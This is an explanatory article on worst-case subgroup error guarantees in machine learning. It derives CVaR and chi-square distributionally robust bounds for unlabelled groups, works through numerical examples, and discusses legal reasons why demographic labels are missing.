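# Performance guarantees for every subgroup above a minimum size when the groups are unknown

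## Average error and groups nobody has labelled

A worst-case subpopulation guarantee is an upper limit on a predictive model's error that holds for every sufficiently large subgroup of a population, including subgroups that nobody has identified. Researchers in statistics and machine learning developed these guarantees because models are usually scored by their average error over everybody, which can be low even when the error for a minority is high. Speech recognisers, for example, have high overall accuracy but make many mistakes on minority accents. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern representation disparity.

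### What ordinary training minimizes

A predictive model takes an *input* $x$, such as a recording or a loan application, and guesses a *label* $y$, such as the words spoken or whether the borrower will repay. The *data distribution* $P$ gives the probability of each pair of input and label in the population. Engineers cannot observe $P$ directly, so they work with a sample of $n$ pairs drawn from it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and training is the search for good values of $\theta$.

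The *loss*, $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, is the penalty that model $\theta$ pays on an example with input $x$ and label $y$; larger is worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When the label is a number, a common choice is the squared difference between the guess and the truth. The *average risk* is the expected loss over the whole data distribution:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

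With the 0-or-1 loss, the average risk is just the error rate. Since $P$ is out of reach, ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the sample instead, which goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM):

$$\hat\theta = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Average risk gives every example the same weight, $1/n$, so a group with a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the total weight. This matters whenever one model cannot suit everybody. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse a simple case in which the task is to choose one number as the guess for everyone and the loss is the squared distance to each person's true value. Suppose nine tenths of people have values scattered around 0 and the other tenth have values scattered around 10. The guess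 with the lowest average risk is the overall mean, 1. Leaving aside the scatter within each group, which adds the same amount to the loss of every guess, the majority's loss is 1, the minority's is 81, and the average is 9. A guess of 5 would give both groups a loss of 25, so 1 is better on average. More data will not reduce the minority's loss, which is high because the objective gives that group little weight.

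### How much an average allows

Suppose a group $G$ makes up a fraction $a$ of the population. The average risk is then a weighted sum of the risk inside the group and the risk outside it:

$$R(\theta) = a\,R_G(\theta) + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rest}}(\theta).$$

Provided the loss is never negative, the second term is at least zero. Dropping it and dividing by $a$ gives

$$R_G(\theta) \le \frac{R(\theta)}{a}.$$

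A model with an average error of 2% can have an error of up to 20% on a group that makes up 10% of the population. Among 10,000 people the model makes 200 mistakes, and all 200 could fall on the same 1,000 people. The limit rises to 40% for a group that makes up 5% of the population and 100% for one that makes up 2%, so the average error doesn't constrain the error on a group that small.

The inequality is tight, since a group reaches the ceiling when everyone outside it has zero loss. This is not unusual for an accurate classifier, most of whose losses are zero. The same arithmetic applies to the worst share of a sample. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows in a proof that if at least a $1-\alpha$ share of the losses are zero, the average of the worst $\alpha$ share equals the overall average divided by $\alpha$.

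The inequality can be read as a weak guarantee for unknown groups, and it requires only an estimate of the average risk. At an average error of 15%, a tenth of the population could still get nothing but wrong answers. A more useful guarantee needs more information than the average.

Waterbirds, a standard test set for image classifiers, provides a real example. It consists of 4,795 composite pictures of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. The background fits the bird in most of them, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. In the experiments of *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached only 60% accuracy on the minority pictures (land birds on water and water birds on land), while a method given the group of every training picture reached 83%. The pictures therefore contained information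 for better predictions that minimizing the average error did not extract. Average accuracy would not have revealed much of this, because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy as well, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

### Why the labels are missing

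When group labels exist, an engineer can compute the loss of each group and train to reduce the highest one. One method that does this, group DRO, is a form of *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution in a chosen set around the data distribution. In group DRO, the set is the list of groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses group DRO as an "oracle", a benchmark that methods without group labels may approach but should not be expected to beat.

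Often there are no such labels, for reasons that are as much legal and social as technical. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations about the demographic data they use to look for bias. Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data had data on gender and age. Outside employment, health care and parts of finance, few practitioners had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. European data protection law gives special protection to data on race, but not to data on gender or age, and many companies prefer to avoid such data altogether. Some lawyers also worry that a company that measures a disparity without a plan to fix it creates evidence against itself.

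In the United States, the rules on collecting sensitive attributes differ by type of loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as voluntary self-tests. For mortgages, the same rules require lenders to request monitoring information. A bank can therefore have labels for its home loans but not for its other credit. Participants from finance told Andrus and colleagues that their institutions infer race from surname and address where they cannot collect it, and that the engineers who build the models do not see even these inferred values. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) found the same inconsistency across employment, credit and health care, where the law requires some companies to collect sensitive attributes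 and forbids others to.

European rules on processing sensitive data have loosened slightly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, lets providers and deployers of AI systems of all kinds process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Previously, only providers of "high-risk" systems had that permission. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), adds that they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and that the regulation creates no duty to look for bias.

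Asking people which groups they belong to doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Very few people answer optional surveys in American finance, and the recorded categories often don't match people's actual groups. A product manager at a social media company warned Andrus and colleagues that users who choose "custom gender" are not necessarily non-binary, and that "unknown" covers both people who declined to answer and people who never got round to it.

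Even if all of that were solved and every record carried ten accurate yes-or-no attributes, there would be 1,024 combinations of them. If a group may also leave some attributes open (women over 60, whatever their income), there are 59,049 groups, counting the whole population as one. A sample of 100,000 people would put about 98 in the average combination and fewer in the rare ones, where a model is most likely to do badly. The attribute that matters may also be one that nobody thought to list. In Waterbirds it is the scenery behind the bird, and in a large collection of text it may be the kind of document. Hashimoto and colleagues give this as a separate reason for doing without labels, since it is often unclear beforehand which demographics deserve protection.

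A group is *known* if the data record who belongs to it. A *latent* group is a part of the population with its own distribution of inputs and labels, whose members nobody has marked. When the groups are known, the highest group risk can be found by calculating the average loss in each group and taking the largest. This is impossible with latent groups because nobody knows whose losses to average. Hashimoto and colleagues do not even assume that the number of groups is known.

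### A bound for every group at once

One can protect all the groups without trying to find them. The modeller chooses a *minimum group size* $\alpha$, the smallest fraction of the population that a protected subgroup may make up, for example 0.1. The modeller then looks for a single upper bound on the model's expected loss that holds for every group of size $\alpha$ or more.

A minimum group size is necessary because without one, a single person would count as a group, and the ceiling would be the largest loss that anyone suffers. Also, no training method can help a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the sample. But the modeller has to choose $\alpha$, because the data do not determine it. A guarantee at 0.1 gives a group of 3% only a cruder ceiling, obtained by the same division as before. Protecting every group above the minimum also means protecting groups that no one would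 care about, and Duchi and Namkoong accept that their approach is more conservative than methods that are given the groups.

The mathematics came from finance. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev wanted to choose investments with small losses on bad days. Banks were then using value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio will stay within with a stated probability, such as 95%. Value-at-risk is hard to minimize and doesn't measure how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. Rockafellar and Uryasev instead minimized the average loss over those worst cases, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and showed that a computer can often do this easily. They said the technique would also work outside finance.

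Machine learning uses the worst 5% of people instead of the worst 5% of days. In 2018 Duchi and Namkoong combined the tail average with distributionally robust optimization, which operations researchers had developed for decisions under an uncertain probability distribution. The same year, Hashimoto and colleagues applied robust optimization to fairness, motivated by John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) then narrowed the protection to groups that differ only in their inputs. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies the tail average to predictions of survival times.

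That narrowing matters because the worst group's error depends heavily on which groups count. In the earlier example, the model made 200 mistakes on 10,000 people. Those 200 people, together with any 800 others, are a tenth of the population with an error rate of 20%. If any collection of people counts as a group, the worst group's error for this kind of loss always reaches the ceiling of the average divided by $a$, so it adds no information to the average. If a group must be recognisable from the inputs, such as applicants from one district, the worst group may have a much lower error rate, because the mistakes may be spread thinly over every district. The guarantee for recognisable groups is usually smaller and more informative, but it is harder to compute because it depends on the expected loss at each input, and most inputs occur only once in the data.

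The amount of data either one needs is described by *upper bounds* and *lower bounds*. An upper bound is a proof that a particular method, given $n$ examples, has an error of at most a certain size. (The ceiling on a group's loss is also an upper bound, but on a different quantity.) A lower bound is a proof that no method can guarantee an error below a certain size on every problem of a given kind. When the two agree, no other method can have a better guarantee for problems of that kind. The *rate* is how fast the error shrinks as $n$ grows. At a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, the usual one for estimating an average, halving the error takes four times as much data. At a rate of $n^{-1/10}$, it takes 1,024 times as much, which is impractical in most applications. The rate matters here because, in the guarantee that Duchi and colleagues prove for groups defined by inputs, it gets slower with every additional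 input feature.

One can compute a worst-group bound for a finished model without changing the model, or choose $\theta$ to make the bound small. Choosing $\theta$ this way raises the average loss. In the example above, guessing 5 raised the average loss from 9 to 25 and lowered the minority's loss from 81 to 25. Experiments would have to show whether the people who gain are a group that anyone had in mind.

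## The worst group of a given minimum size

A bound that holds for every group needs a definition of "group" that doesn't rely on names or labels. The theory treats a group as an ingredient of the population. A distribution $Q$ is a *subpopulation of size at least $\alpha$* if the data distribution is a blend of $Q$ and something else:

$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \quad\text{for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q'.$$

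Here $a$ is the group's share of the population and $Q'$ is the distribution for everyone else. If speakers with a certain accent make up 15% of users, the distribution of their recordings is a subpopulation of size at least 0.1, and so is the distribution of recordings from the other 85%. $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ denotes the set of all subpopulations of size at least $\alpha$.

Let $W$ be a number attached to each example. If groups may be picked by input and label together, $W$ is the loss; if only by input, $W$ is the expected loss at that input. The argument below is the same for both. The *worst-group risk* is the largest average of $W$ over the set:

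$$\mathcal{W}_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[W].$$

(The symbol "sup" means the maximum, or the value that the averages approach if none of them reaches it.) The set contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one, but the search reduces to minimizing over a single number.

### Groups as limited reweightings

The *density ratio* $L = dQ/dP$ is how many times as common an example is in the group as in the population. The ratio is never negative, and its average over the population is 1. Duchi and colleagues prove in two steps that a distribution belongs to $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ exactly when its density ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$.

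Suppose first that $Q$ is in the set. For any collection $A$ of examples, the blend gives $P(A) = aQ(A) + (1-a)Q'(A)$. The last term is at least zero, so

$$Q(A) \le \frac{P(A)}{a} \le \frac{P(A)}{\alpha}.$$

No collection of examples is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group as in the population, so $L \le 1/\alpha$.

For the converse, suppose $L \le 1/\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1. Define the rest of the population as what remains after taking out a share $\alpha$ of $Q$:

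$$Q' = \frac{P - \alpha Q}{1-\alpha}.$$

$Q'$ is a probability distribution. It is never negative, because $\alpha Q(A) \le P(A)$, and its total is $(1-\alpha)/(1-\alpha) = 1$. Rearranging its definition gives $P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)Q'$, so $Q$ is in the set.

In a sample of $N$ examples, each example has probability $1/N$, so the cap on the ratio becomes a cap on each example's weight. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) expresses the worst-group risk as the largest weighted average loss when the weights add up to 1 and none is above $1/(\alpha N)$. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, no weight can be above 0.01, so the weights must cover at least 100 examples.

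A group defined this way can include only some of the people with identical records. The product $\alpha L$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the proportion of people of a given kind who belong to the group. If half of the patients with a certain record have an undiagnosed illness, then the group of ill patients has $\alpha L = 1/2$ for that record. No rule based on the records could separate them from the other patients, but the definition still counts them as a group.

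### From groups to a tail average

The cap on the ratio leads to the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev used for portfolios. Pick any number $\eta$, the *threshold*, and any density ratio $L$ allowed by the cap. Write $(W-\eta)_+$ for the excess of $W$ over $\eta$, counted as zero when $W$ is below $\eta$. Since $L$ averages 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[LW] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(W-\eta)] \le \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[L(W-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(W-\eta)_+].$$

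The first inequality follows from dropping negative terms, and the second from $L \le 1/\alpha$. Since the left side is the group's average, every choice of $\eta$ gives an upper bound on every group's average.

For one choice of $\eta$ and $L$ both inequalities become equalities. Let $\eta$ be the value that $W$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$ and reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\alpha$. Set $L = 1/\alpha$ for examples above $\eta$ and $L = 0$ for examples below it. Examples exactly at $\eta$ get whatever ratio between 0 and $1/\alpha$ brings the average of $L$ to 1. Then $L(W-\eta)$ equals $(W-\eta)_+/\alpha$ for every example, including those at the threshold, where both sides are zero. So the largest group average equals the smallest upper bound:

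$$\mathcal{W}_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}_P[(W-\eta)_+]\right\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(W).$$

("Inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for minima.) The proof also shows that the worst group is the share $\alpha$ of the population with the highest values of $W$. The best threshold is the value of $W$ at which this group begins. Duchi and colleagues show that if $W$ always lies between 0 and some maximum $M$, a best threshold lies in that range too.

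The formula makes training practical. When $W$ is the loss and the loss is convex in $\theta$ (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the expression in braces is convex in $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, so a standard optimizer can search for the model and the threshold at the same time.

### Ten losses worked by hand

Suppose a model has ten equally likely losses: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. Their average is 2.9. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the worst group consists of the two highest, with an average of 8. The formula agrees. At a threshold of 6, only the loss of 10 has an excess, namely 4, so the expression is

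$$6 + \frac{1}{0.2}\cdot\frac{4}{10} = 8.$$

A threshold of 3 gives 8.5 and a threshold of 8 gives 9. Both are valid bounds, but higher than necessary. Any threshold from 4 to 6 gives exactly 8, because the worst fifth of the ten losses is exactly two losses, the smaller of which is 6, and the next largest loss is 4.

At $\alpha = 0.25$ the tail has room for two and a half losses. It takes all of the 10, all of the 6 and half of the 4:

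$$\frac{10 + 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4}{2.5} = 7.2.$$

Each weight is capped at $1/(0.25 \cdot 10) = 0.4$. The two highest losses have weights of 0.4 each, and the loss of 4 has the remaining 0.2. The only best threshold is now 4. The formula gives $4 + 4 \cdot (6+2)/10 = 7.2$ there, and 7.4 at both 3 and 5.

If the ten losses belong to ten people, a group cannot include half a person. The smallest group with at least a quarter of the population then has three people, and the worst such group has an average loss of only 6.67. If each loss belongs to 1,000 people, the worst group can be formed from the 2,000 people with losses of 10 or 6 and 500 of the 1,000 people with a loss of 4. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) studies this difference for financial losses, where "expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR. The worst average over groups of whole people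 depends on how finely the population can be divided, and CVaR is the highest value it can take.

Splitting the boundary loss also keeps the result from jumping when $\alpha$ changes slightly. A simpler rule would average every loss at or above the threshold. That average is 8 when the threshold is 6, but at $\alpha = 0.21$ the threshold falls to 4 and the average drops to 6.67, while the CVaR falls only from 8 to 7.81. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR always changes continuously with $\alpha$ and never falls as $\alpha$ shrinks.

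At $\alpha = 1$, the density ratio cannot exceed 1 and must average 1, so the only group is the whole population and the worst-group risk is the average risk. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the worst-group risk approaches the largest loss that occurs with positive probability. With ten equally likely losses, it reaches that maximum once $\alpha$ falls to 0.1.

The table compares the CVaR with two simpler bounds for the same ten losses. The first is the mean divided by $\alpha$. The second is the mean plus $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations, which follows from a Cauchy–Schwarz calculation in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026). The standard deviation of the losses is 2.95.

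| Minimum group size $\alpha$ | Average divided by $\alpha$ | Bound from mean and standard deviation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 29.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 |

### What the bound covers

Suppose the CVaR of a model's loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.3. Then every group with at least a tenth of the population has an expected loss of at most 0.3. The bound applies even to overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60 and women over 60, provided each makes up at least a tenth of the population. Nobody has to name the groups or know how many there are.

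The same bound holds after some changes in the population. If no kind of user becomes more than ten times as common next year, that year's average loss is also at most 0.3. The bound does not apply to kinds of users who never occur in $P$, because no reweighting of $P$ can produce them. It also assumes that the losses for each kind of user stay the same.

$W$ can be something other than a loss. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* concerns AI agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. An update might improve the agent on average but make it worse at some kind of task it used to do well. The proposed check takes $W$ to be the absolute change in expected reward on each task. If the average change is at most $\delta$, a group with a share $w$ of the tasks could still change by $\delta/w$ on average. Keeping the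 CVaR at or below $\delta$ instead limits the average change to $\delta$ for every group with a share of at least $\alpha$.

A group whose share $a$ is below $\alpha$ has only the cruder ceiling mentioned earlier. If losses are never negative, the group's average loss is at most $(\alpha/a)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, which can be shown by adding other people to the group until its share reaches $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0.1$, the ceiling for a group with a 3% share is about 3.3 times $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$.

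The bound can also be far from the true loss of every group that someone cares about. If the ten losses above are split into one group with 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 and another with 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1, the groups average 2.8 and 3.0. The CVaR at 0.5 is 5, because the worst half takes the highest losses from both groups. Hashimoto and colleagues expect a tight bound when everyone in a group has the same loss, since the tail then coincides with a group. In their worst case, a group with a low average has a few members with very high losses. Those members fill the tail, so training is directed at improving a group that was already doing well.

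*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) uses a simple bound that can be loose in this way. A decision tree sorts past cases into "leaves", and a planner bases each new decision on the cases in one leaf. If every leaf of every candidate tree holds at least $N_{\min}$ of the $N$ past cases, then the CVaR at $N_{\min}/N$ is an upper bound on the average cost in any leaf. This CVaR is the average cost of the $N_{\min}$ most expensive cases, even if they have nothing in common and no tree would put them in one leaf.

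### Choosing the minimum size

Sometimes a policy sets $\alpha$ directly. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give the example of an organisation that wants good performance for any group with at least 20% of its data. They also suggest choosing $\alpha$ from the size of a reference group. In their example on dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, they want to protect patients of every race aged 50 or older. The smallest of these groups has 5% of the patients, so they set $\alpha = 0.05$. The guarantee then covers every other group at least that large, including those defined by combinations of age, race and genetics that nobody anticipated.

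Duchi and Namkoong consider how much robustness to ask for an open question in general, and offer two rules of thumb. The first is to sort the training data by label value into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the setting whose model has the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out sets. The second is to compare the settings on a small extra sample from a group known to be harder than average. Neither rule adds to the guarantee that comes with the chosen setting.

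A smaller $\alpha$ protects more groups but raises the bound and makes it depend on fewer examples. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.01$, the worst-group risk is the average of the ten largest losses, some of which may come from mislabelled records. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) find in *DORO* that such outliers make worst-case training unstable.

When nobody can settle on a value of $\alpha$, one can fix the acceptable loss instead. Li and colleagues define

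$$\alpha^\star = \inf\{\alpha : \mathcal{W}_\alpha \le \bar{\ell}\,\},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the highest average loss that the modeller would accept for a group. This is the smallest group size at which the guarantee still holds, and they call it a *certificate of robustness*. A small $\alpha^\star$ is good news, since it means that even small groups have an acceptable loss. An $\alpha^\star$ of 0.6 means that some groups of just under 60% of the population have an unacceptable one.

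In the example of ten losses, suppose the highest acceptable average is 6. The top three losses average 6.67 and the top four average 5.75, so $\alpha^\star$ lies between 0.3 and 0.4. If the tail includes the top three losses and a fraction $f$ of the fourth, its average is $(20 + 3f)/(3+f)$. This equals 6 when $f = 2/3$, so $\alpha^\star \approx 0.37$. If the highest acceptable average were 2.5, no value of $\alpha$ would meet it, because the whole population averages 2.9. With real data, $\alpha^\star$ has to be estimated from a sample, so the estimate has some error.

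### The chi-square ball

Hashimoto and colleagues do not use the set $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ directly. They protect against every distribution within a certain distance of $P$, and choose the distance so that all sufficiently large groups lie inside. Their measure of distance is the *chi-square divergence*, the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_P[L^2] - 1.$$

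The *chi-square ball* of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with a divergence of at most $r$. The ball has to contain all of $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ to give any guarantee for groups of size $\alpha$.

The smallest radius that achieves this takes one line to derive. Since $L$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$, $L^2$ is at most $L/\alpha$. The average of $L$ is 1, so the average of $L^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$ and

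$$D(Q\,\|\,P) \le \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

No smaller radius works if the population contains a group of size exactly $\alpha$ with whole members, because the group's ratio is $1/\alpha$ inside it and 0 outside, which makes the inequality an equality. The smallest radius is therefore $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, or 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence balls* (2026) contains the matching result in the other direction. A ball of radius $r$ contains a distribution confined to an event of probability $m$ only if $r$ is at least $(1-m)/m$, the same expression with $m$ in place of $\alpha$.

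Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 81 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Their proof replaces $(L-1)^2$ with its largest possible value at every point, although the ratio $L$ can be that large for at most a tenth of the population. The larger ball is still valid, but by the formula $m = 1/(1+r)$ it protects groups as small as 1.2% of the population, much smaller than the modeller asked for.

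Some authors, including Duchi and Namkoong, put a factor of one half in front of the divergence, so the same ball has half the radius. Either way, the worst-case risk over a ball has a formula much like the one for CVaR, with the excess squared. In the version without the half, it is

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\left(\mathbb{E}_P[(W-\eta)_+^2]\right)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

| At $\alpha = 0.1$ | Smallest ball | Ball of Hashimoto and colleagues |
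|---|---|---|
| Radius, without the half | 9 | 81 |
| Radius, with the half | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Multiplier $\sqrt{1+r}$ | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Smallest group size protected in full | 10% | 1.2% |

Hashimoto and colleagues print a still larger multiplier, about 12.8. They define the divergence without the factor of 1/2 but use the multiplier $\sqrt{1+2r}$, which is correct for the definition that includes it. Zhai and colleagues give a consistent version. The mismatch raises the bound but leaves it valid. It can also change which model the training selects. Hashimoto and colleagues find the model that minimizes the squared excess for a fixed $\eta$, then search for the $\eta$ that gives the lowest bound. The multiplier doesn't affect the best model for a given $\eta$, but a larger one can lead the search to a different $\eta$.

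Their proof also has a small gap for groups larger than half the population. For a group of 80%, their formula gives a radius of 0.0625, but the group's divergence can be 0.25. This is harmless in practice because they take the radius from the smallest group, which cannot exceed half the population when there are two or more separate groups. *Contextures* (2025) still uses the larger radius, in the convention with the factor of one half, for groups of up to about 37%.

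The choice of radius can matter a lot. For the ten losses at $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR is 8. The smallest chi-square ball (radius 4) gives 8.43, while the ball of Hashimoto and colleagues (radius 16) gives 10, the maximum, because it contains the distribution that puts all the weight on the worst loss.

Even the smallest ball contains distributions that are not groups of size $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a reweighting in the ball can give 1% of the population 31% of the total weight, whereas in $\mathcal{Q}_{0.1}$ that 1% can have at most 10%. The worst risk among named groups is therefore always at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-square risk, as Zhai and colleagues state. Hashimoto and colleagues still prefer the ball because it is straightforward to optimize and did better in their experiments than other balls of its kind.

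### How the best model changes as groups shrink

So far the model has been fixed. If the modeller instead chooses $\theta$ to minimize the CVaR, the best $\theta$ depends on $\alpha$. Duchi and Namkoong work out the limit in two simple cases.

In the first, the population is a mixture of finitely many groups. Group $v$ has share $p_v$, and its members' values are scattered around a centre $\theta_v$ with the same Gaussian noise in every group. The model is a single guess for everyone, and the loss is half the squared distance. At $\alpha = 1$ the best guess is the overall mean, $\sum_v p_v\theta_v$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the best guess approaches the *minimax* guess, the one with the smallest loss on its worst group. This is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group centres, and it does not depend on the shares $p_v$. Finding it would normally require knowing the groups.

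The proof depends on how quickly Gaussian tails shrink. As $\alpha$ falls, the threshold $\eta$ rises without limit, and only very large losses count. People in groups whose centres are farther from the guess are more likely to have such losses, and the ratio of their probability to that of people in nearer groups grows without limit as $\eta$ rises. Eventually this ratio outweighs any difference in the groups' sizes. The tail then consists almost entirely of people from the farthest groups, and moving the guess towards the minimax point reduces their loss.

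The guess that minimizes the CVaR can approach its limit slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. In the earlier example of nine tenths of people around 0 and one tenth around 10, the ordinary guess is 1 and the minimax guess is 5. If the scatter is Gaussian with variance 1, minimizing the CVaR gives about 4.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and about 4.6 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The guess at $\alpha = 0.1$ falls short of 5 even though the minority is exactly a tenth of the population, because when the guess is near 5, the worst tenth of individuals includes many members of the majority who happen to have large losses.

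The second case is linear regression, where each group has its own coefficients $\theta_v$, its own spread of inputs $\Sigma_v$ and its own noise variance $\sigma_v^2$. There may be infinitely many groups. The expected squared error for group $v$ is

$$(\theta-\theta_v)^\top\Sigma_v(\theta-\theta_v) + \sigma_v^2.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, minimizing the CVaR gives the ordinary least-squares fit. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the solution again approaches the minimax fit, which minimizes the largest group error, under some technical conditions that always hold when the number of groups is finite. A group's error includes its noise variance, which no choice of $\theta$ can reduce. If one group is much noisier than the rest, it may have the largest error at every $\theta$ that fits the others reasonably well, and the minimax fit is then just the best fit for the noisy group.

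## Groups defined by inputs, or by inputs and labels

The groups that the guarantee covers depend on whether $W$ is the loss or the expected loss at each input. This choice can change the same classifier's worst-group risk from 5% to 100%.

### Three ways to define a group

The *joint guarantee* takes $W$ to be the loss itself:

$$\mathcal{W}^{\text{joint}}_\alpha(\theta) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\ell(\theta; X, Y)\big).$$

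When groups can depend on both inputs and labels, a group is any large enough subpopulation of input-label pairs. Loan applicants from one district count as a group, and so do applicants from that district who failed to repay.

The *marginal guarantee* uses the *conditional risk*, the expected loss at an input averaged over the labels that the input can receive:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x, Y) \mid X = x], \qquad \mathcal{W}^{\text{marg}}_\alpha(\theta) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(X)\big).$$

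A group's distribution of inputs may now differ from the population's, but the distribution of labels for any given input must be the same. For example, among loan applicants with identical records, those inside the group repay as often as those outside it. Duchi and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate when human annotators produce the label by looking at the input, but not when some unrecorded factor affects the label and varies between groups.

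Between these lies a guarantee for groups defined by a few *core attributes* $Z$, such as age and race, or the length of a prompt. Li and colleagues replace $\mu(x)$ with the expected loss given the attributes:

$$\mu_Z(z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; X, Y) \mid Z = z], \qquad \mathcal{W}^{Z}_\alpha(\theta) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu_Z(Z)\big).$$

Defining groups by chosen variables $Z$ suits a modeller who cares about shifts in only some variables. Duchi and colleagues give the example of popular image collections, which draw mostly on western Europe and the United States. Someone who wants equal performance across places can let $Z$ be the location and ignore every other difference between pictures. If $Z$ is the same for everyone, the result is the average risk. Setting $Z = X$ gives the marginal guarantee, and $Z = (X, Y)$ gives the joint one.

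The names vary between papers. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses "marginal CVaR" for the tail average of the loss, called the joint guarantee here.

### Averaging over labels never raises the value

Take any group of inputs whose density ratio $r(x)$ is at most $1/\alpha$, and give its members labels by the population's rule. The density ratio of a pair $(x, y)$ is then also $r(x)$, whatever the label, so the group satisfies the joint definition as well. Its average loss is the same under both definitions, since $\mathbb{E}[r(X)\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}[r(X)\,\mu(X)]$. The joint guarantee therefore takes its maximum over all the groups that the marginal guarantee considers, plus those whose ratio varies with the label. A maximum over more groups cannot be smaller:

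$$\mathcal{W}^{\text{marg}}_\alpha(\theta) \le \mathcal{W}^{\text{joint}}_\alpha(\theta).$$

By the same argument, adding an attribute to $Z$ adds groups and can only raise the value or leave it unchanged.

The inequality is a case of a general property of risk measures in finance. Rahsepar and Xanthos (2020), in *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures*, study measures that never rise when one divides the possible outcomes into cells and replaces each outcome with the average of its cell. CVaR has this property, which they describe as a belief that balancing out should not increase risk. They prove that, under a continuity condition, the measure of the original outcomes equals the supremum of its values over all finite divisions into cells. Applied to losses, this means that someone who may divide a population by any criterion, including the losses themselves, can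 get as close to the joint value as they like using only cell averages.

### When the two values agree

The joint and marginal values are equal exactly when one of the worst groups in the joint sense can be described by inputs alone. Any worst group in the joint sense has a density ratio of $1/\alpha$ for every loss above the threshold $\eta$ and 0 for every loss below it. A ratio that depends only on the input has a single value at each input. So if the joint and marginal values are equal, no input can have losses both above and below $\eta$, except for a set of inputs with probability zero.

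If the probability that a loss equals $\eta$ is zero, this condition is also sufficient. Otherwise, equality also requires that inputs with a possible loss above $\eta$ make up at most a share $\alpha$ of the population, and that inputs with a possible loss below $\eta$ make up at most $1-\alpha$. The remaining inputs always have a loss of exactly $\eta$, and the group can include as many of them as needed to reach its size.

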